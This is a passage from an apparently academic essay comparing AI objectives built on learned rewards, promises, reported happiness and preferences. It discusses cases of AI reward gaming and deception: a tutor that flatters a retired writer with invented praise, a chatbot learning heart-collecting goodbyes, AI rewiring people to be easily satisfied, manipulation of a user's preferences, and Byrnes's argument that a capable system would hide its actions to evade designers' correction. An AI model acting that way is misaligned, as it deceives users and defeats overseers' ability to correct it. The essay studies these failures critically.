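The learner has priced the promise at $42,900. If a publisher now offers $45,000, the model predicts that she will accept with a probability of 0.89, and a system acting for her would take the job. If she had also turned down $100,000, the price would have been $102,900. It is always about $2,900 above the largest offer she has refused. A more cautious learner could average over every value of w, weighted by its probability, but it would still accept once offers reached about $60,000.

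The translator may really have a price, as many people do who say they have none. Her refusals don't show that she has one, though, because the model assumed it from the start. We can add the hypothesis that no fee would move her and give it an initial probability of 10 per cent. Four refusals are certain on this hypothesis, and have a probability of about 0.136 if she has a price. The probability that no fee would move her therefore rises to

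0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.136) ≈ 0.45.

A refusal of $100,000 would raise it to 0.94. So the same kind of evidence can support a very different conclusion once the learner can consider it.

It remains unclear what the system should do at 45 per cent. If breaking a promise that has no price counts as infinitely bad, even a 1 per cent chance that she has made one would rule out every fee. If it counts as finitely bad, the designer has chosen a price after all. Asking her would be more sensible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is unsuitable outside narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. The alternatives they list are utilities with several components and models of whether and how people make their values commensurable.

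### A weight, a constraint or an excluded reason

A designer could represent the promise by a weight, as the learner did. The system could then compare the promise with anything else that matters, including things nobody thought of when she made it. The drawback is that a large enough fee always outweighs the promise, unless the value of money levels off. Even if it does level off, the system may accept a large risk of breaking the promise. Suppose a fee of m thousand dollars is worth m/(m + 50), which never reaches 1, and keeping the promise is worth 1. No fee is then large enough to justify accepting a job that was certain to break the promise. But the system would accept a $50,000 job that carried a 40 per cent risk of leaving the diary unfinished, because the fee is worth 0.5 and the expected score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, against 1 for refusing.

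A constraint removes every option that breaks the promise and lets the system choose the best of the rest. No fee can justify breaking the promise, and the designer doesn't need to put a number on its value. However, if the translator's daughter fell seriously ill and needed her every evening for a year, most people would think that her daughter should come before the diary. Constraints can also conflict. If the translator has promised her daughter that she will be at home and her friend that she will finish the book, and she can't do both, the constraints rule out every option.

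Risk is another difficulty, because nothing she does makes it certain that she will finish, so a strict constraint would rule out every action. The designer might allow any action that adds no more than a 1 per cent risk of failure. But fifty actions that each add 1 per cent would leave her with a probability of only 0.99⁵⁰, about 0.61, of finishing. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but choosing that limit requires a trade-off between the promise and everything else.

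Raz's earlier *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) suggests a different representation. It introduced exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education. The cost of a school may still be a reason against it, but it's not one that Colin may act on. He hasn't promised to choose any particular school, and he still has to weigh everything that concerns his son.

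The translator's promise could exclude fees from consideration in the same way. A system that followed this rule would refuse $45,000 and $45 million alike, but it would consider her daughter's illness. It would also consider a discovery about the book, such as that the diary names a neighbour who secretly informed for the police and would be in danger if people found out.

| Representation | A fee of $45,000 | Her daughter is seriously ill | The diary endangers a neighbour |
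|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of $42,900 | Drops the diary | Drops it if the care is worth more than the weight | Drops it if the danger counts for more than the weight |
| Constraint | Finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| Fees excluded | Finishes | Weighs the care against the promise | Weighs the danger against the promise |

I think the last row comes closest to how conscientious people treat promises, but it is also the hardest to build. The system needs to know which reasons the promise excludes, and it can't learn this from her refusals, because they would look the same if she had ruled out every reason for stopping. The boundary between excluded and permitted reasons is also easy to blur, because money can buy nearly anything. If the fee would pay for her daughter's treatment, the system has to decide whether to count the offer as a fee or as treatment. A system that benefits from accepting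 could learn to describe every fee by the best thing it might buy. The designer also still has to find weights for the reasons that the rule doesn't exclude.

Any of these representations also needs a way for a commitment to end. David Gauthier held that it can be rational to act on a disposition because having it is good for you, even when the act itself is not. Parfit (2001) objects with the case of a man whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Since the past benefit was greater than the future loss, Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit finds this hard to believe, though he grants that such a view has some appeal for promises, where people gain from being trustworthy.

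A system that treated every commitment as permanent would side with Gauthier even when the commitment had become disastrous. A promise ordinarily ends when the person who received it releases the promiser, but the translator's friend is dead, so she has to judge what he would have said about the neighbour. A system could help her by finding his letters or other drafts, which might give her a good reason to stop or to leave out a name. Finding only that she was tired of the work would not give her such a reason.

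### Binding oneself against later temptation

Being tired of the work is a separate problem, and people often deal with it by limiting what they can do later. On Monday the translator gives a neighbour her television cable and asks her to keep it until Friday. On Thursday evening the translator asks for it back.

Hyperbolic discounting can explain both choices. On one simple version, a reward of size V that is D days away is worth V/(1 + D) now. Suppose that watching television on Thursday is worth 5 at once, while working that evening gives her the satisfaction of a finished chapter on Friday, which is worth 8. Her preferences are as follows:

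- On Monday, television is worth 5/4 = 1.25 and work is worth 8/5 = 1.6, so she prefers to work.
- On Thursday, television is worth 5 and work is worth 8/2 = 4, so she prefers television.

With exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor, so the comparison comes out the same way on both days. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that this is the only form of discounting with that property. Experimenters have found that people reverse their preferences as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

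A learner that interprets each choice separately will have trouble explaining her behavior. On Monday she goes to some trouble to lose an option, which a consistent planner would never do merely to avoid choosing it later. On Thursday she wants the option back. The learner can attribute this to random error or to a change in her tastes during the week. Sen saw the same difficulty in tests of rational choice theory. People like variety, so a single choice is often too small a unit to study, but an observer who follows choices over time will find it hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste.

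We can learn more from her two choices together than from either alone. By handing over the cable, she shows which of two preferences she would rather act on. This is a small part of the ranking of rankings that Sen thought choices could not reveal. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people sometimes bind themselves under pressure or to foolish plans.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016), showed how a system could learn from such behaviour. It simulated hyperbolic discounters walking through a small neighbourhood to find something to eat. A naive planner assumes it will stick to its plan, so it sets out for a vegetarian café by a route past a doughnut shop, and gives in when it gets close to the shop. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation, as the translator did on Monday, and takes a longer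 route.

Their learner worked backwards from the route by calculating how probable it was under different combinations of preferences, beliefs and ways of planning. A learner that assumed consistent planning would conclude that the naive planner liked doughnuts best, but theirs could infer that the planner had wanted to eat at the café and given in to temptation. When they asked people to explain similar behaviour, people often gave the same sort of explanation.

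This was an early demonstration in very simple worlds, and the researchers had to write the possible biases into the model themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that extending this approach is risky because a list of known biases may leave out important ones. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested learning people's biases together with their preferences. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had shown a year earlier that behaviour alone can't separate the two, even if the learner favours simpler explanations. The same choices could come from someone who pursues her preferences imperfectly or from someone who is completely bad at pursuing the opposite ones. There are also several ways to define hyperbolic discounting, according to the 2024 work on discounting, so a designer must choose one before learning begins.

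Even a correct model of temptation would leave out part of the translator's case. Such a model treats the finished chapter as a reward that she wants on Monday and undervalues on Thursday. But if she is keeping her promise although no outcome of the work appeals to her, there may be no day on which the rewards favour continuing. To explain why she goes on, we would then have to add a large, invented future reward to the model, which would again treat her promise as something to trade off against other rewards.

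A model of temptation may also give too much weight to what she wanted on Monday. She might ask for the cable because she is weak, or because three evenings with the diary have convinced her that her friend would not have wanted her to continue. If she was tempted, she will probably be glad on Friday that the neighbour refused, but if she has changed her mind, she will still want to stop on Friday and the following week, when there is nothing on television to tempt her.

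## Objectives built on pleasure and reported happiness

A designer who can't work out what the translator really wants might try to measure how she feels instead. People report their feelings readily, and an objective based on feelings needs no theory of promises or authorship. But a system can't observe feelings directly. Something happens to a person, she feels something as a result, she shows or reports the feeling, and the system turns the report into a number:

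event → feeling → report → score

Errors can enter the number at every arrow. Feelings are a poor guide to events, because people get used to changes in their lives and because very different events can feel the same. In histories A, B and C, for example, the mathematician is equally sure that she has proved her theorem. Reports can also misstate feelings. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for a further half-minute while the water warmed slightly. Most people then chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. At the last arrow, the scoring rule can convert a report into the wrong number, as when software classifies a grimace as a smile.

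All these errors can affect a survey, but a system that acts to raise the score can also exploit them. It can raise the score by improving people's lives, but also by changing how they react to their lives, influencing what they say, or supplying inputs that the rule scores incorrectly.

### Affect, life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Researchers mainly measure happiness as affect or as life satisfaction. Affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, which researchers can record by prompting people on their phones several times a day. Adding it up over time gives roughly the total that Bentham had in mind. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of her life as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The WELLBY, or well-being-adjusted life year, is one point on that scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises a thousand people from 6 to 6.5 for two years therefore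 produces 1,000 WELLBYs.

Measures of momentary affect and life satisfaction can give different results for difficult work. A novelist who is stuck on a chapter may report feeling miserable whenever her phone prompts her to rate her mood, and still say that her life is going well because she is writing the book she always meant to write. People judge their lives partly by what they have achieved, so life satisfaction reflects some of the value of achievement that affect misses.

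An objective based on reported happiness counts achievement only through what people believe they have achieved, so an assistant that can produce that belief without the achievement can still raise the score.

Suppose a retired postman starts writing short stories with an AI tutor. His life satisfaction was 6 before he started, and without the tutor it would stay there. An honest tutor's criticism lowers it to 5 for a year, then his stories improve and he reports 8 for the next four. A flattering tutor could produce the same reports by criticising harmless flaws for a year, then praising stories that are no better and sending him admiring letters from invented readers. It could also praise him from the start. In either case, he never discovers the deception.

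| What the tutor does | Report in year 1 | Reports in years 2 to 5 | WELLBYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches him honestly | 5 | 8 | −1 + 4 × 2 = 7 |
| Flatters him after a year of criticism | 5 | 8 | −1 + 4 × 2 = 7 |
| Flatters him from the start | 8 | 8 | 5 × 2 = 10 |

Honest teaching and the slower flattery tie at 7 WELLBYs, and immediate flattery scores higher than both. Adding a question about whether he felt he was accomplishing something, as a flourishing index might, would not break the tie, since he would say yes in both cases. A measure of affect would probably favour flattery even more strongly, because it would count every frustrating hour at the desk.

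### Hibbard's machines and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

The best-known dispute about rewarding machines for human happiness began with *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column by a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard distrusted fixed laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes like a lawyer. He wanted machines to love people instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire this learned recognition into more complex machines as their basic values, so that the machines were rewarded for behaviour that led to human happiness.

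Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, which the machine might raise by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to act like a mother who values each of her children and concentrates on whichever one needs her.

In a draft chapter on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked whether a network trained in this way would group a tiny picture of a smiley face with real smiling faces. If it did, a sufficiently powerful AI might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In a mailing-list message of June 2006, Hibbard added that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions more accurately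 than we do.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that telling two images apart is easy, but deciding which of them to count as smiles is hard. He imagines a system trained on labelled examples of smiles, frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which must then classify eleven new items, including two molecular smileys. There are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways to sort the new items into smiles and non-smiles, all consistent with the training examples. Which one the system picks depends on how it generalises. People exclude the molecular smileys because they know what they want the category for, and the examples don't contain that information.

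I think Yudkowsky is right that there is no contradiction. The part of the AI that plans could correctly distinguish a smiley from a person, while the recogniser that assigns rewards, which engineers fixed when machines were simpler, still classifies the smiley as a happy face. But Hibbard had already moved away from a fixed recogniser in 2004, when he suggested that the machine should keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky replies that the machine would then mass-produce whatever its concepts counted as people agreeing. This further assumes that its concept of a person would fail as well as its concept of a smile, though a machine that chose whom to recognise would have an incentive to choose those that agree.

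In his other example, the recogniser accepts exactly the expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only produce them by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The recogniser still identifies the smiles correctly, but they no longer reveal what people feel.

Hibbard (2008), in *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, replaced expressions of happiness with a requirement that machines value the "long-term life satisfaction" of all other intelligent minds. He withdrew the idea four years later. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He calls this an instance of a general problem that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had described. In Dewey's version, which Hibbard (2011) reports in *Model-based Utility Functions*,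 artificial agents will change their environments to score well without doing what their designers intended. Modifying people is one such change, since people are part of the AI's environment.

Hibbard never accepted the argument about smileys, which he said was now moot, but he conceded another problem that is in some ways worse for his proposal. The AI could alter the postman's brain so that he is content with any life, and he would then sincerely report 10 out of 10. A better recogniser would help with a galaxy of smileys, where the score is high and nobody is happy, but it would not help with the postman, because the recogniser has made no mistake there. A designer might forbid the system to change people, but teaching also changes what satisfies them, so she would have to say which changes were acceptable.

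### Maximised pleasure and satisfied desire

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test moral theories by imagining that a genie will enforce one of them throughout the universe, forever. This "Golem Genie" has enormous power and follows its instructions exactly, without applying common sense. If told to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the best possible experience endlessly.

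A designer could try to prevent this by specifying human pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm draw on research suggesting that pleasure is a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. A powerful system could use drugs or surgery to add as much gloss as possible to everything people experience. It might be easier for the system to restructure their brains so that all the gloss went to one experience that takes almost no resources to supply, such as lying still on the ground. An instruction to minimise suffering would also fail, because painlessly killing everyone would satisfy it.

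They find a similar problem with satisfied desire, even in the strict sense that requires the desired thing to happen. If two chess players both want to win a match, at most one can get what they want. If the system makes both of them want only to lie on the ground, it can satisfy both completely. A single person's desires also conflict, and no possible world can satisfy an inconsistent set. The system can avoid that difficulty too by rewriting the desires.

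Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of these worlds that we value more than pleasure. But what people value may differ from what is good for them, as Silverstein argued about the experience machine. Muehlhauser and Helm's examples also combine several things readers may dislike, including the end of humanity and endless repetition. A hedonist can reply that repetition repels us only because it soon becomes dull in ordinary life, and the example rules out dullness. The genie is more useful as a test of what happens when a capable system pursues the objective, because the instruction to produce human pleasure allowed an outcome that nobody giving it would have meant, with people lying on the ground.

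### Systems that learn from expressed feeling

Engineers have built small versions of Hibbard's machines. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a model built with data from 498 people who trained an artificial agent by pressing keys to rate its behaviour. The model learned to predict the ratings from the trainers' facial expressions. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used viewers' facial reactions to improve a program that draws sketches. It also mentions work from 2016 that used a person's facial expressions directly as a reward, scoring how pleased and engaged the person looked. None of these systems could do much to change a person's expression except perform its task better.

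Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can leave on its replies. Users leave a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, but the researchers raised the share to 10 per cent in the million examples they used to train a reward model. This model learned to predict the probability that a reply would receive a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

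In a live test, the chatbot trained with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the one trained with no weight on them, and the chatbot with the highest weight received 28 per cent more. If the starting rate was about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies, the larger increase is 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became noticeably more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose. The heart model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

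When training put too much weight on getting hearts from users, the chatbot began to repeat endings like "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues had noticed that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly, which probably explains the habit. A goodbye can therefore attract a heart whether or not the conversation has helped. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of replies with hearts went with 8 per cent higher odds of this. They don't claim that hearts measure satisfaction itself. The link with continued use is evidence that people like the product, but a writer might also come back because the chatbot flatters them.

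The chatbot could learn this habit without understanding anyone's feelings, because it needed only a regularity in the data and a reward for exploiting it. The example is modest, and the researchers found the habit and adjusted the weights. Ratings have other weaknesses as training data, whether or not they express a feeling.

### Rewards from measured consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want to move away from rewards that depend on people judging an answer before they know how it turns out. An expert who rates a recipe without tasting the cake can't reward a recipe that is better than she realises. They propose "grounded rewards", which come from the consequences of what the system does. A health assistant might use the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a cook's assistant might ask whether the cake was tasty.

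Some of these signals don't depend on feelings or reports. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results gains nothing by telling a failing pupil that she speaks beautifully. The retired postman is harder to help, because no exam can show that a short story is good the way one can show that someone has learned the subjunctive. The tutor could use sales or strangers' opinions instead, but these would sometimes reward a worse story.

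Silver and Sutton also propose that a neural network choose and combine these signals according to the user's goal, with feedback such as her satisfaction level adjusting that choice over time. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals below it. If the Spanish pupil enjoyed compliments more than exams and rated her lessons accordingly, the upper level could gradually reduce the weight on her exam results. That would depend on what she was rating. Asking about her progress would preserve the weight on exam results better than asking how she liked the lesson, but only while she knew how well she was doing.

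Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning systems, makes a more drastic criticism in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A system rewarded for its user's heart rate and exercise, if it had enough power, might do best by forcing the user to do endless cardio under threat of death. If designers added a penalty for signs of distress, the system would look for the nearest plan that the penalty missed. Byrnes doesn't find the upper level reassuring. He understands it to select weights for perhaps a hundred signals, though he admits he is unsure of this. A sophisticated way of choosing weights doesn't help if every combination would lead a very capable system to behave dangerously.

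The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports Silver and Sutton's more hopeful view that systems in constant contact with the world could notice unintended consequences and that user feedback could refine their rewards. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. For example, when the CoastRunners boat goes round in circles, its designers can change the reward. He expects correction to fail once a system can foresee it and hide what it is doing, because the system will plan around the designers' intervention as it would any other obstacle.

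His argument depends on every available combination being dangerous. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and he thinks some safe reward function probably exists. He also considers rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour. This would give the system less reason to seize control of its user but would also keep it from planning far ahead. That is a serious drawback for achievement, because a tutor that looked ahead only an hour would have no reason to accept a bad first year for the sake of four good ones, as an honest tutor does.

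### The joy of discovery in a pill

Grounded rewards and better recognisers are meant to make the score more accurate. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky describes a case in which the feeling is real and accuracy is not the problem. The futurist Greg Stock had predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and would be so much more fun than real research that it could not compete. Yudkowsky told him that he would never take them, even if that was true.

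Yudkowsky thinks that the full value of a discovery requires both a genuine discovery and someone who takes joy in it. He sees no value, for example, in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures if nobody ever sees them. We could give joy a value of 4 by itself and add 6 if the discovery behind it is real. The mathematician's joy would then be worth 10 in history A and 4 in history B, and a proof that gave nobody any joy would be worth 0. An experience-based objective can't reproduce those values. Yudkowsky also cares whether people reached a good life by their own efforts, even if they would never notice that someone else had arranged it.

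One man's refusal shows only what he wants, and many of the people Weijers surveyed were willing to enter an experience machine. An exchange in the comments on Byrnes's essay suggests why so many others would refuse such a pill. A reader asked why a mathematician would turn down a drug that made her feel she had solved the Riemann hypothesis. Byrnes guesses that curiosity and the wish for admiration drive such a person. A pill that gave her only a false memory of the proof would satisfy neither, and she can see this when she chooses. He thinks some people would agree to be told the solution secretly and take the credit, but many would not enjoy admiration they had obtained under false pretences.

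This explanation is about motives and leaves open what is good for her. But it shows why her choice can conflict with a happiness score even if pleasure shaped all her desires. She judges the pill by what she knows beforehand, while the score depends on how she feels afterwards, when she has forgotten taking it. A system whose only objective is a high score has a reason to give her the pill without asking.

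### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can fairly object that many of these cases have little to do with pleasure. Hedonists value pleasure itself, and hearts, smiles and survey answers are only ways of measuring it, so a system that interferes with these measures has not followed hedonism. To see how much this reply resolves, we can imagine a meter that measures everyone's pleasure exactly and that no system can tamper with.

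| Case | Is the feeling real? | Does the perfect meter remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular smiley faces | No | Yes |
| Faces wired into permanent smiles | No | Yes |
| A goodbye that collects a heart | Not necessarily | Yes |
| People altered so that they are easy to please | Yes | No |
| The flattered postman | Yes | No |
| The joy-of-discovery pill | Yes | No |

The reply succeeds in the first three cases. In the others, the meter is accurate, so a hedonist has to defend the result or show that it would be unlikely. She could say that altering people would terrify them, but it might not if it were done quickly or secretly. If people altered in this way really enjoy their lives more, hedonism implies that their lives go better.

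She has a better practical argument against flattery, which is that people tend to find out. Suppose the postman's meter readings match his earlier reports, and let q be the probability that he discovers the deception after one year. If he does, his score drops to 4 for the remaining four years. Immediate flattery then gains, on average,

2 + (1 − q) × 8 − q × 8 = 10 − 16q.

Honest teaching gains 7, which is more than this only if q is above 3/16, or about 19 per cent. So a hedonist has a good reason to want an honest tutor when lies are easy to detect. The reason weakens as the tutor gets better at deceiving him, and at q = 0 flattery gains 3 more than honest teaching.

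A committed hedonist will say that the tutor should flatter the postman in that case, since he enjoys his life more and never learns the truth. Anyone who thinks the postman benefits from really learning to write has to add more than 3 points for it before the tutor will teach him. Even an accurate record of his feelings can't show whether he has earned those points.

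## Objectives built on satisfying preferences

The retired postman wants his stories to be good. The flattering tutor only makes him believe that they are, so his desire goes unsatisfied even though he never finds out. An objective that counts satisfied preferences can therefore give that tutor a lower score without listing good writing as valuable in itself. It seems to avoid the experience machine objection for the same reason, because most of a person's preferences are about the world rather than how it seems to her.

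Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a standard definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which someone desires P if he is inclined to act in ways that would generally bring about P if his beliefs were true. P is a state of the world, such as the stories being good. On a rival theory, someone desires P if he is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to him that P. He still desires for P to be true rather than for it to seem true, but a system that learned from his pleasure would register that pleasure whenever he believed P, even if P was false.

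A person's desire can also be satisfied without her knowing it. In *Hedonic Subjectivism*, Pallies (2025) describes violinists who play at a party and never learn whether anyone listened. One of them, a beginner, dreams of having the room's attention. Pallies thinks that if the guests did listen, her life contains one more good thing, although she feels the same either way. The mathematician in history B, by contrast, wrongly believes that her desire is satisfied. In both cases, a preference-based objective depends on whether the desire is satisfied, whatever the person believes.

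### Russell's proposal and the assistance game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made preferences the basis of a general design for AI in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only objective would be to realise human preferences. It would start out uncertain what they were and learn about them from what people do. Russell uses "preferences" to cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* he argues that this already guards against machines that do everything for people, since people "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled".

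*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, says Russell thinks of preferences as choices between whole future lives, as if a person could watch a film of each and pick one. The reader objects that nobody could take in so many possible lives, and that even a very powerful computer would have to simplify them. The choice also depends on what the film shows. The mathematician has no way to choose between A and B if the film shows only what she sees, but she can prefer A if it also shows the fault in the computer check.

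Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already turned the idea into a game, of a kind that researchers now call an assistance game. The players are a human and a robot. A parameter θ fixes what the human wants. She knows θ and the robot doesn't, though both know how probable each value was at the start. At every step both see the state s of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. The reward for the step is

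R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. Both players receive this same reward and try to make its expected total over time as large as possible. The robot does not take over her tastes. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should try to get her coffee, and it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.

Because the human and the robot share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example from the paper, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that she prefers paperclips. If it began by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it now estimates that a paperclip is worth 0.75 to her and makes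 90 of them, which are actually worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, she gets 1.00 and shows the robot that she values the two almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 from her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. A method that assumes people always act efficiently would misinterpret this kind of teaching.

The reward depends on both players' actions, so the game can give a higher reward when the mathematician writes a proof than when the robot writes the same one. Rewarding the whole ten-year project would still require a memory of who did the earlier steps. But the form of the objective does not rule out achievement, as it would if the score depended only on experience.

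### Desires that don't benefit the person who has them

A satisfied desire is not always good for the person who had it. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who has an apparently fatal disease. He strongly wants her to recover, then forgets about her. Years later, she recovers. If every satisfied desire benefits its holder, Parfit's life has gone better, even though he never learns of her recovery. He finds this implausible and suggests counting only desires about one's own life.

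The philosopher Mark Overvold raised a related problem in 1980. Suppose that what is best for a person is whatever she most wants, all things considered and with full information. Then anyone who knowingly and willingly gives something up for others is doing what is best for herself, and self-sacrifice is impossible. Sen and Hausman disagree about how to define preference, but both want to allow for such choices. Overvold's solution was to count only desires for things that could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. The stranger's recovery doesn't require Parfit to exist, so his desire for it doesn't count.

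These restrictions can also be tested on a novelist who wants her book to find readers but dies before it does, and on the translator, who finds the diary dull but keeps her promise to finish it.

| Which desires count for a person's good | The stranger recovers | The mathematician proves her theorem | The novel finds readers after its author's death | The translator keeps her promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
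| All of them | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit | Benefit |
| Those she learns are satisfied | None | Benefit | None | Benefit |
| Those about her own life (Parfit) | None | Benefit | Probably a benefit | Benefit |
| Those that require her to exist at the time (Overvold) | None | Benefit | None | Benefit |

Two of the restrictions that deal with the stranger also exclude the novelist's success, which many people would regard as the achievement she worked for. Parfit's version does better because it can treat the book's fate as part of how her life's work turned out. But it is vague. If a man fought in a war and wanted his country to win, Parfit's version doesn't settle whether victory after his death is a success in his life.

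The rules misjudge the promise for both the friend and the translator. Her friend wanted someone to finish his translation, but he is dead and will never know, so Overvold's rule and the rule about learning both give his wish no weight. The translator's wish to keep her word does concern her own life, so satisfying it counts as a benefit to her in every row of the table. Overvold's original problem then returns, because what she would call a sacrifice counts as a gain.

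Pallies's own theory handles this last point better, because it says an attitude makes something good for a person only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it. If the translator takes no pleasure in finishing, finishing isn't good for her in this way, although she might still dread breaking her word, which would make breaking it bad for her. Pallies also shows that two people can rank outcomes the same way even though one stands to gain a benefit and the other to avoid a harm. Another violinist at the party, a diva, takes an attentive audience for granted and hates being ignored. She and the beginner both prefer a room that listens, but being heard benefits the beginner, while being ignored harms the diva. However, the problem of the stranger returns, since Parfit was certainly disposed to take pleasure in her recovery and the theory therefore doesn't rule out that it was good for him.

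Russell can avoid much of this, because his machine is supposed to realise preferences whether or not they benefit anyone. It could help the translator finish the diary without having to classify the work as good for her. That suits commitments, but the objective then no longer measures how well people's lives go, so an assistant could not use it to tell her that she was giving up too much to keep the promise. The objective also leaves open whether Parfit's wish about the stranger should count as much as the stranger's own wish to live, which matters once a system has to add up several people's preferences.

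### Wanting the theorem and wanting to prove it

An assistant that has recorded only the mathematician's wish for a proof will supply one. If she wanted to prove the theorem herself, the assistant has taken away her chance to do so. It pursued its objective correctly, but the objective should have specified that she be the one to prove the theorem.

Uncertainty can help. Let p be the probability, according to the assistant, that she wants to prove the theorem herself. Suppose that handing over a proof is worth 10 to her if she wants only the theorem and 2 if she wants to prove it. Leaving her to work is worth 6 in the first case and 10 in the second. Asking her first costs 0.5 and reveals the answer. The expected values are:

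- hand over the proof: 10 − 8p
- leave her to work: 6 + 4p
- ask, then do what she wants: 9.5

At p = 0.1 these are 9.2, 6.4 and 9.5, so the assistant asks even though it is 90 per cent sure that she wants only the theorem. Asking is best when p is between 1/16 and 7/8. This is an advantage over a system with a fixed objective, which would have no reason to check.

The advantage disappears if p starts at zero. In the assistance game, designers choose the set of possible values of θ before play begins, and a robot that updates its beliefs in the standard way can never learn a preference outside that set. If every θ in the set concerns only which theorems exist, the robot will treat the mathematician's protests as noise, or as a sign that she wanted a different theorem.

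A designer could add authorship to the list, but the mathematician's wish may have further conditions. She may want to prove the theorem without hints, before her rival, or by the method her late supervisor favoured. Twenty such conditions, each of which her wish may or may not include, give 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. In the original method for solving these games, a planner chose an instruction for the human for every possible θ. With three actions and only twenty values of θ, there are 3²⁰ sets of instructions, about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human in the game already knows everything relevant. Its method also drops the requirement that she act rationally. It could solve larger games, in which the human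 still taught the robot and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching.

But these games assume that the mathematician knows θ, and she may never have weighed her two wishes against each other. If she first compares them when the assistant asks, she may partly form her preference by answering, and a differently worded question might have led her to a different one.

### Preferences that the system can change

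Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum pointed out, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recall, that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Judith, the gifted poet who has to do housework, might in time stop wanting to write. An assistant that satisfied her adapted preferences would help with the laundry and never mention poetry, and it would score highly. Adaptation isn't always a loss, since a person may be right to give up an unreachable ambition. But Judith's present preferences don't show whether she has accepted a real limit or been deprived of something she could have had.

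An AI system can also cause the adaptation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to allow for this. In their model, θ stands for a person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The same event can then score differently under different values of θ.

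In their small example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first showing scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives each further showing +100. If the system scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time, then n showings earn

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2).

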